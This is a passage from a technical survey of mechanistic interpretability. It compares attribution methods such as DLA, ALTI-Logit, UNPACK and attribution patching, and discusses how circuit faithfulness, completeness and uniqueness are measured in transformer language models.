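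DLA most clearly misses head 11 in layer 30, which attends to earlier mentions of the similar code. Its exact effect was 0.27, close to the 0.31 of the second-ranked head in layer 39, but its DLA score was only a quarter as large. When Saha Roy blocked its attention to those mentions, the head's effect disappeared. An analyst who relied on DLA would find where the model writes the distinguishing character but would probably overlook the head that looks up the alternative.

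Correcting the gradient changed the list of important heads less than one might expect from the table. In a rerun on 50 summaries, the old and new rankings for ordinary code characters shared 30 of their top 40 heads. Two heads in layer 27 that act through later layers moved up in the new ranking. Saha Roy judged every set of heads by exact intervention, so the study's main results don't depend on the faulty scores. For chapter letters, ablating the top eight heads removed 62% of the margin. Copying their outputs into a run on another patient's summary restored 67% of the original decision, while copying the outputs of eight random heads had no effect.

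Integrated gradients did worse than a single gradient here, although they did better than plain EAP in GPT-2 small. Saha Roy suggests that interpolating every layer at once pushes the model into states it doesn't normally reach. Integrated gradients therefore aren't a safe default, and an analyst should check them against a few exact ablations before relying on them.

### Passing credit backwards from one prompt

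Some methods avoid the contrast prompt by starting from the direct contributions and working backwards through a single run. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early example, ALTI-Logit, designed to trace a prediction to input tokens. It first calculates how much each layer's attention adds to the logit from each source position, which is DLA split by source. But by the middle of a model, the stream at one position contains information from many tokens, so ALTI-Logit estimates what share of each stream came from each input token and divides the credit accordingly.

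In the paper's example, a layer adds 10 logits to "time" from position 2 and 4 from position 3. The word "upon" supplies half of the stream at position 2 and a quarter at position 3, so it receives

10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6 logits

For "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 small gives "has" a logit 3.1 higher than "have", and ALTI-Logit attributes the difference mainly to "report", the word that determines the verb. Ferrando and colleagues found that the method matched linguists' expectations better than gradient and deletion methods did. Matching those expectations is a weaker test than an intervention, because a model may use a different cue from the one linguists expect.

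ALTI-Logit also treats attention weights as given. It assigns credit based on the information that heads move, so a component that only affects where a later head attends receives no credit for that effect. An S-inhibition head would therefore receive almost no credit. The method also traces only the logits that attention adds, not those that MLP blocks add.

UNPACK, the tracing procedure that Chen and colleagues published in May 2026, covers both gaps because it also follows queries, keys and MLP neurons. How it divides credit affects what the result means. If credit I arrives at a component whose parts contribute vectors vᵢ, each part receives

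Iᵢ = I · (vᵢ · d) / Σⱼ (vⱼ · d)

At the output, d is the direction that raises the answer's logit. One step further back, d becomes the component's own output vector. From there on, UNPACK scores inputs by how much they contribute to the component's whole output, including parts unrelated to the answer. A head that supplies most of a vector can receive most of the attribution, even if the answer depended on a small part that came from elsewhere.

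UNPACK's formula needs a minimum divisor because the contributions it divides by can nearly cancel. For example, two parts that contribute +3.0 and −2.9 sum to 0.1, so without the minimum, one unit of credit would become +30 for the first and −29 for the second. With the minimum, UNPACK no longer conserves credit exactly.

Jantsch and colleagues instead correct the reading direction. They pass the answer's unembedding vector backwards through the model, adding a term at each layer for what later components would do with an input in each direction. A component's score is the dot product of its output with the adjusted vector at that depth. After the last layer, the vector needs no adjustment, so the score is DLA without the normalisation.

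On tests that delete input tokens from prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, this method scored 28.1 for factual recall (higher is better), compared with 19.6 for the last layer's attention weights and 14.6 for integrated gradients. On reading comprehension it scored 74.8, only slightly higher than the 72.4 for average attention weights. These results concern tokens, so they provide little evidence about whether the scores of early heads are right.

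Both newer methods hold the attention weights or activations from the actual run fixed at some point, then use a rule to divide credit among their causes. UNPACK splits credit equally between queries, keys and values, and Jantsch and colleagues also set weights for these three routes. A different weighting would move credit between components even if the model stayed the same, which cannot happen with a patching result.

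### Which conclusions change

Gradient and patching methods matter least for components in the last layers, because few later components can respond to their output and DLA often ranks these components well. The methods are most useful when a component acts at earlier positions or through a later head's queries, or when later components erase its output. A high DLA score for an early component is provisional until patching shows that its effect on the logits remains after the later layers have run.

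Patching and gradient methods don't determine whether a mechanism is concentrated or spread. In the clinical coding study, ablating eight heads removed most of the chapter margin, which suggests a concentrated mechanism, but it took 92 heads to account for 80% of the measured importance, and 429 heads had reliably positive effects while 546 had reliably negative ones. Measuring total instead of direct effects gives a different distribution, but the analyst still has to choose what to count.

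Some of those effects may not concern the decision. Saha Roy ran the same procedure at random points in the reasoning text, with a random letter as the supposed answer. There was no decision to explain at these points, yet 309 heads appeared to support the letter and 282 to oppose it. These heads sharpen or flatten the distribution over letters wherever they act. Saha Roy therefore subtracted each head's effect at these points before ranking it. When the check was repeated with this correction, no heads appeared to support or oppose the letter.

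### What the contrast prompt decides

Patching and its gradient estimates all use the difference z′ − z between a component's activations on the two prompts. A component with the same activation on both prompts therefore scores zero, no matter how much the model's output depends on it.

In the earlier Colosseum example, some heads respond to the subject and others to the relation "is in the country of". If the contrast prompt replaces "The Colosseum" with "The Eiffel Tower", heads that respond only to the relation hardly change, so patching attributes the answer to the subject heads. Patching would favour the relation heads if the contrast prompt kept the Colosseum but asked for its city. DLA with a zero baseline counts both groups on the original prompt. An attribution that looks spread under DLA can therefore look concentrated under patching just because the contrast prompt kept the subject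 or the relation the same.

Tasks with a standard contrast have the same limitation. For the Mary and John prompts, Hanna and colleagues replaced the second "John" with a third name, which leaves the model with almost no preference between Mary and John. This isolates the detection of the repeated name. Heads that register the two names in the first clause score zero, because the replaced name comes later and their activations are identical on both prompts. *AtP* acknowledges a related problem with queries, which can show a negligible effect if they happen to have the same value on both prompts.

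Replacing a component's output with its average avoids choosing a second prompt, but the average must still be taken over some text. Saha Roy averaged over the patient's prompt and the model's reasoning, so a head whose output stayed constant across that text would score zero. Methods that trace credit backwards have the opposite problem, because they also credit constant contributions. Chen and colleagues needed matched controls to expose the constant credit in layer 0, which brought back the choice of a contrast that their method had avoided.

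## Whether a small circuit that passes faithfulness tests is the mechanism

Attribution and patching both rank components or connections. To turn a ranking into a circuit, a researcher keeps the highest-ranked ones, ablates the rest of the model, and checks whether the behaviour remains. The 26-head circuit for the Mary and John task passed this test, retaining 87% of the full model's logit difference. But other circuits can pass the same test, including some that share few members with the first.

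### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues call a circuit faithful if running it alone gives an average logit difference on the task close to the full model's. They add two criteria, completeness and minimality, because a faithful circuit can still be a poor account of the model.

Suppose a model contains two separate copies of the same circuit, C₁ and C₂, and answers correctly if either one works. C₁ is perfectly faithful, but it is only half of what the model uses. The completeness criterion exposes this by removing the same components from the circuit and from the model. For every subset K of C, the gap

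|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. If K is the whole of C₁, nothing is left of the circuit, but the model still answers correctly using C₂. The gap is large, so C₁ is incomplete.

Minimality rules out components that do nothing. For each component v in C, there must be some set K of other circuit components such that removing v changes the result substantially once K has been removed. C₁ and C₂ together meet this standard, because the answer depends on every part of C₁ once C₂ has been removed. If the test removed only v, every component of a duplicated circuit would appear to do nothing.

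The Mary and John circuit has too many subsets of heads to test them all, so Wang and colleagues tested only some. When they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads from both the circuit and the full model, the two had similar logit differences. A greedy search for the worst subsets found gaps of up to 3.09 between them, almost as large as the full model's logit difference of 3.56. Most of these subsets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. Every head passed the minimality test, though some changed the logit difference by little more than 1%.

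The researchers also tried a simpler circuit with 13 of the 26 heads, leaving out the negative name movers, the backup name movers and the weaker induction and duplicate-token heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. The full circuit is therefore no more faithful, but completeness gives some reason to prefer it. When random subsets or whole classes of heads were removed, the model did much better than the simpler circuit, probably because the simpler circuit has no backups. Both circuits did about equally badly when a greedy search chose the heads to remove.

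Researchers define completeness differently. Van Breda and Acar ablate the whole circuit in an otherwise intact model and check that the behaviour disappears. This is roughly the 2022 criterion with K equal to C. This test would detect the duplicated circuit, but it doesn't cover smaller subsets.

### What a score of 100% means

Wang and colleagues report faithfulness as the ratio F(C)/F(M). Hanna and colleagues also account for how the model does on the contrast prompts:

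faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Here m is the circuit's performance, b is the full model's performance on the original prompts, and b′ is the full model's performance on the contrast prompts. A circuit scores 0 if it does no better than the full model does on the contrast prompts, and 1 if it matches the full model on the original prompts.

On the Mary and John task, Hanna and colleagues measured the full model's logit difference as 3.80 on the original prompts (b) and 0.03 on the contrast prompts (b′). A circuit with a logit difference (m) of 3.10 would have a normalised score, (m − b′)/(b − b′), of 3.07/3.77, or 81%, and a plain ratio, m/b, of 82%. The two formulas give very different scores on a task where the model must name a capital's country. The contrast prompt names another country's capital, so the model strongly prefers the other country, and b′ is −6.72 while b is 6.12. A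 circuit with no preference between the two countries (m = 0) has a plain ratio of 0% but a normalised score of 6.72/12.84, or 52%.

Scores can also exceed 100%. In the first toy model, heads A and B together add 4.0 to Mary's lead over John, head C subtracts 1.2, and the whole model's lead is 3.0. If ablated components contribute nothing and the heads don't affect one another, a circuit of A and B has a logit difference of 4.0, which is 133% of the model's. Adding head C lowers the score to 93%. The three-head circuit describes the model better, but a researcher who chose the circuit with the highest score would leave head C out.

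This also happens in real models. Van Breda and Acar found a 50-component circuit for the logarithm operator that ranked the right symbol first in 66% of cases, compared with 31% for the full model. On a task in which the model names a category, such as "gems" for diamonds, Hanna and colleagues found that one EAP-IG variant produced a circuit that fully matched the model, while circuits built from real patching scores did worse. They suspect that the EAP-IG circuit may have omitted important heads that work against the answer. Because of this risk, they select connections by the absolute size of their scores.

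The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*, 2025) has a track for comparing circuit-finding methods, with a public leaderboard and a private test set. Each method submits circuits of many sizes, and the benchmark summarises their faithfulness across those sizes, which avoids having to pick a single cut-off. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes the benchmark's two scores. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the faithfulness curve, and it favours methods that find components with a positive effect. The circuit–model distance also gives credit for finding components with a strong negative effect. That paper argues against crediting negative components and puts the distance results in an appendix. But the distance seems the better measure for explaining how a model works, because head C, like head A, affects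 the toy model's output.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of EAP-IG performed best on average among the methods compared on the benchmark. In a later competition, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), entries did particularly well if they combined several methods or filtered out components whose contributions were unstable. These gains suggest that a single run of one method picks up a good deal of noise. The scores reward circuits for matching the model's performance, so two methods could get the same score with quite different circuits.

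### One circuit, many scores

The 87% figure for the Mary and John circuit depends on how Wang and colleagues ran the test. They ablated whole heads by replacing their outputs with averages, and kept each circuit head only at the token positions where the circuit uses it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varied these choices on the same circuit in GPT-2 small. They also found that no two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed had used the same procedure.

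| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Use outputs from another prompt instead of averages | Lower, though not reliably when ablating connections |
| Ignore token positions | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Use only sentences that name John before Mary | Higher |
| Average the prompts' percentages, not their logit differences | Substantially higher |

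The faithfulness score could be above 100% or below 0%, depending on the combination of ablation choices. Wang and colleagues defined their circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions, so ablating connections at those positions is the test that best matches their claim. The median score under that test was well over 100%. Miller and colleagues point out that this result would have made Wang and colleagues less confident and might have led them to include different connections.

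The last row of the table follows from arithmetic. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 4, both average 3, so the circuit scores 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 200% and 80%, which average 140%. The percentage can be very large on a prompt where the model barely prefers either name, and Miller and colleagues found some in the tens of thousands. Even the middle half of the percentages spanned up to 50 points. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

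Some of this variation arises because different ablations remove different information. Miller and colleagues studied tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so they knew the right circuits in advance. One program outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". In its transformer, an attention head uses one connection from the input only to get each token's position. Positions are the same on every prompt, so replacing the connection's value with its value on another prompt changes nothing, and the connection is left out of the circuit. Replacing the value with zero removes the position, so zero ablation includes the connection in the circuit.

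When the researchers used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three search algorithms they tested recovered it perfectly. They conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define a best circuit unless the ablation is also specified. For the Mary and John task, a circuit found with zero ablation would include any components that signal that a name should come next. Averaging over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit wouldn't need those components. Two circuits found with different ablations may both be right because the ablations test different things.

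### Shared members without shared behaviour

Researchers often judge a new circuit by how many components it shares with a known one. A common measure is the Jaccard overlap, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no components.

Hanna and colleagues showed that a circuit can overlap heavily with a manually found one and still be unfaithful. In GPT-2 small, they took the smallest circuit from plain edge attribution patching that contained at least 90% of the components in the manual Mary and John circuit. Its faithfulness was 0%. The equivalent circuit for a task about comparing years was 51% faithful.

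They also ran circuits on each other's tasks. The circuits for naming a category and for naming a capital's country had a Jaccard overlap of 0.58. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task. Two circuits for different versions of the year-comparison task had a similar overlap, 0.64, but each worked well on the other's task. Across all pairs, overlap and performance had a correlation of 0.86. Much of that correlation came from the extremes, since circuits with almost no overlap fail on each other's tasks.

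Overlap between circuits is a poor guide to faithfulness because it counts all members equally, while a circuit can fail because it lacks a single connection, such as the one from the input embeddings to the first MLP block. Hanna and colleagues recommend measuring faithfulness separately, and testing each circuit on the other's task before concluding that they share a mechanism.

### Thirteen to remove, eight to keep

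For individual predictions in his 12-layer model, Oskin removed the direct contributors at the position of the prediction, starting with the largest, until the predicted token changed. This took a median of 13 components, whereas removing 13 random ones usually didn't change the token. Some predictions didn't change even after he removed every main direct contributor, and the median excludes these.

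He then looked for a small set of components that could produce the token with every other neuron and attention channel at that position set to zero. Other positions ran normally, so attention channels in the set could still read from earlier ones. The search started with the contributors whose removal had changed the prediction. If they failed to produce the token, the search found the member whose output had fallen furthest below normal and restored the components that supplied its input. Once the set produced the token, the search removed members until no more could be removed without losing the token.

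Oskin tried this on 150 predictions. In 12%, the token embedding alone produced the right token, so he set those aside. The search succeeded on 115 of the rest, with a median of 8 components out of 46,080. Eight random components never produced the right token, and the eight largest direct contributors did so on 7% of predictions.

The two-step toy model shows why keeping only the largest direct contributors usually fails. Its late head ranks first by direct contribution, but when it is the only head kept, it receives no signal and writes nothing. A working circuit must also include the early head, even though that head's direct contribution is zero. Ranking by direct contribution is therefore a poor way to assemble a circuit that can run alone, though it is reasonable for finding components whose removal does damage.

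The two medians also show that the prediction doesn't depend on 13 indispensable components, since a set of 8 can produce the token. More likely, the model has several ways to reach the same token, and blocking them all requires removing about 13 top contributors.

To see whether the search always finds the same set, Oskin repeated it from random starting components on a separate sample. The search succeeded on 85% of predictions, compared with 89% from the usual start, and both starts gave a median size of six. The resulting sets had a Jaccard overlap of 0.31, close to the 0.33 for two sets of six that share three members. Random sets of these sizes would have an overlap of 0.0004, so the searches tend towards the same components, but about a fifth of the pairs had no member in common.

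Adding components indiscriminately doesn't solve the problem. Failed searches had restored an average of 489 components. Most sets also depended on their context. When Oskin kept a set at a position in another text, it produced its original token only 7% of the time.

It is less clear how closely these sets resemble the intact computation. A neuron in the set typically gets only about a tenth of its input from other members, and the rest comes from components that the test sets to zero, so it runs on a very different input from usual. In a related search, Oskin replaced the missing components with each layer's fixed linear map, which keeps the model closer to its normal state. That search needed a median of 18 components, compared with 16 when the missing components were set to zero. Finding small sets therefore doesn't depend on zeroing the other components at the position, but a set that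 can produce a token isn't necessarily how the full model produced it.

### Circuits that recur and circuits that are specific

Each of Oskin's sets explains one prediction, whereas a circuit for a whole task should recur from prompt to prompt and matter more to its own task than to others. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested both properties in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, each with two to four billion parameters. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the Mary and John task, a multiple-choice task about colours, and the easy and hard versions of a science quiz.

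For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every unit with EAP-IG or RelP and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the units, and once with individual MLP neurons. The task's circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of the prompts' circuits. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.

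Specificity was measured as the drop in accuracy from ablating a task's own circuit, minus the average drop from ablating the other five tasks' circuits.

| Units and scoring method | Median reuse | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

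Circuits of heads and blocks are almost the same on every prompt, but under EAP-IG, ablating another task's circuit harms a task nearly as much as ablating its own circuit. This is in large part because the circuits share MLP blocks. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, all six EAP-IG circuits share 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks make up more than 90% of the EAP-IG circuits. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they used averages instead of zeros, which matters because setting whole blocks to zero could damage almost any task.

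They also tested whether the components that belonged to one task's circuit but not to another's were specific to that task. This was true only for addition, where ablating the exclusive components removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the rest, ablating the exclusive components hurt other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

Neuron circuits have the opposite problem, because the few neurons that recur are important to their task but make up a tiny part of what the method selects on any one prompt. In a model with 350,000 neurons, a 10% cut-off puts 35,000 in each prompt's circuit, and at the median rate fewer than 1,400 of those belong to the task's circuit. Neurons recurred much less than heads and blocks at every cut-off from 1% to 30%, so the 10% cut-off alone doesn't explain the low recurrence, though it may include thousands of irrelevant neurons.

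Unlike ablating the other neuron circuits, ablating the one for the Mary and John task left accuracy unchanged. If these models solve the task mainly with attention heads, as GPT-2 small does, a search restricted to MLP neurons would miss most of the mechanism. In a smaller test on one Gemma model, Li and Subramani found that circuits of sparse autoencoder features didn't combine the strengths of both kinds of unit. They were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

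The choice of scoring method changed the circuits more than the choice of task did. For the same task and model, EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and blocks had a Jaccard overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. The contrast between consistent blocks and specific neurons holds under both methods, but which components a particular circuit includes depends at least as much on the scoring method as on the task.

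### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether circuits with different components also compute different things. In their main task, literal copying, the model should continue a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" with D. They kept the task the same but varied the tokens, drawing them from four bands of training-data frequency and from a control sample that followed the natural frequencies.

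The researchers searched for circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that repeatedly removes the connections that affect the output least. They ran it three times in each of five conditions on each of five Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits. The circuits differed between token-frequency bands, and those for rare tokens were consistently larger. Looking only at which connections the circuits contain, one might conclude that the model copies rare and common tokens in different ways.

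Running the circuits gave no reliable evidence for that conclusion. Connections found in only one band's circuit also helped on the other bands. A core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Swapping internal representations between bands also showed that the representations were interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the mismatch "phantom specialization".

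Repeated runs on the same band also gave different circuits. The researchers attribute this to redundant routes in the model, which let the algorithm remove any one of several connections but not all of them. Small differences in the prompts then determine which connections remain. On this account, each search finds one of several interchangeable circuits.

In the standard faithfulness test, many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, even if the search selected only one. They are effectively testing a much larger circuit than the one they report. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

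To check whether their tests could have missed a real difference and so produced the negative result, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, ablations had already shown that the two rules used different groups of components, and the same tests detected the difference. In the copying experiments, the tests could still miss an advantage smaller than about one to three percentage points of accuracy. They also would not detect specialisation at particular token positions or among features inside a component. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

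These results complement those of Li and Subramani. Unrelated tasks can share most of their components, and circuits with different connections can do the same job, so how much two circuits overlap is weak evidence of whether they use the same algorithm. The shared core could also contain many components that other tasks need. Running it on an unrelated task would help to show how much of it is specific to copying.

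Oskin's results are harder to fit into this account. His searches also found alternative sets, but he did not test whether sets that share no members compute the token in the same way. A model might predict "have" because the subject is plural, or because the phrase appeared earlier in the text, so two sets that reproduce "have" could compute it in different ways.

### Does non-uniqueness defeat the claim?

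If several circuits pass every test, passing cannot show that any one of them is the mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that a single discovered circuit doesn't uniquely identify a mechanism. They still defend the weaker claim that the circuits they found for the copying task implement the same computation. On that view, finding several circuits undermines a claim that one particular set of components is the mechanism, but not a claim about which algorithm the model uses.

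Méloux and colleagues, cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues, exhaustively enumerated the possible explanations of toy models. They found that several different circuits satisfied the usual criteria, as did several different interpretations of what a circuit computes. If that also happens in larger models, standard tests don't identify a unique algorithm or a unique list of components.

Hanna and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that many circuits may be faithful but that a circuit both faithful and complete "should be relatively unique". In the example with two copies of a circuit, C₁ and C₂ are each faithful, but only the two together are complete. Some apparent rivals would then be parts of one larger mechanism. However, a circuit that includes every redundant route may no longer be small. Nobody can check every subset of a circuit to confirm that it is complete, and the Mary and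 John circuit failed when researchers searched for the worst subsets.

To be complete, a circuit must also include routes that the model may not normally use, such as backup heads. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads took over. But an explanation of what produced "Mary" in the intact model could reasonably leave out heads that contributed little until the ablation.

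How much a missing route matters depends on what the circuit is for. An engineer who wants to disable a behaviour needs to find every route, because the behaviour could survive through one that the circuit omits. Li and Subramani's results suggest that removing a circuit of heads and blocks can also damage unrelated tasks. If the goal is to explain the algorithm, the circuit can leave out a duplicate route that works in the same way as one it includes.

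Evidence that a circuit implements a particular algorithm has to come from a test other than faithfulness. Wang and colleagues tried one such test of their claim that GPT-2 small discards a name that occurs twice. A rule that avoided the subject of the last clause would give the same answers on the original prompts. The two rules differ when a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" comes before the last clause, because both names then occur twice. Avoiding the subject still gives "Mary", but discarding duplicates should no longer do so reliably.

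On prompts like this, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead of Mary, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the increase. This supports the claim that the model uses duplicate detection, regardless of which heads belong on the list. But the model still preferred the right name in about three quarters of cases, and Wang and colleagues say they don't fully understand how it handles these prompts.
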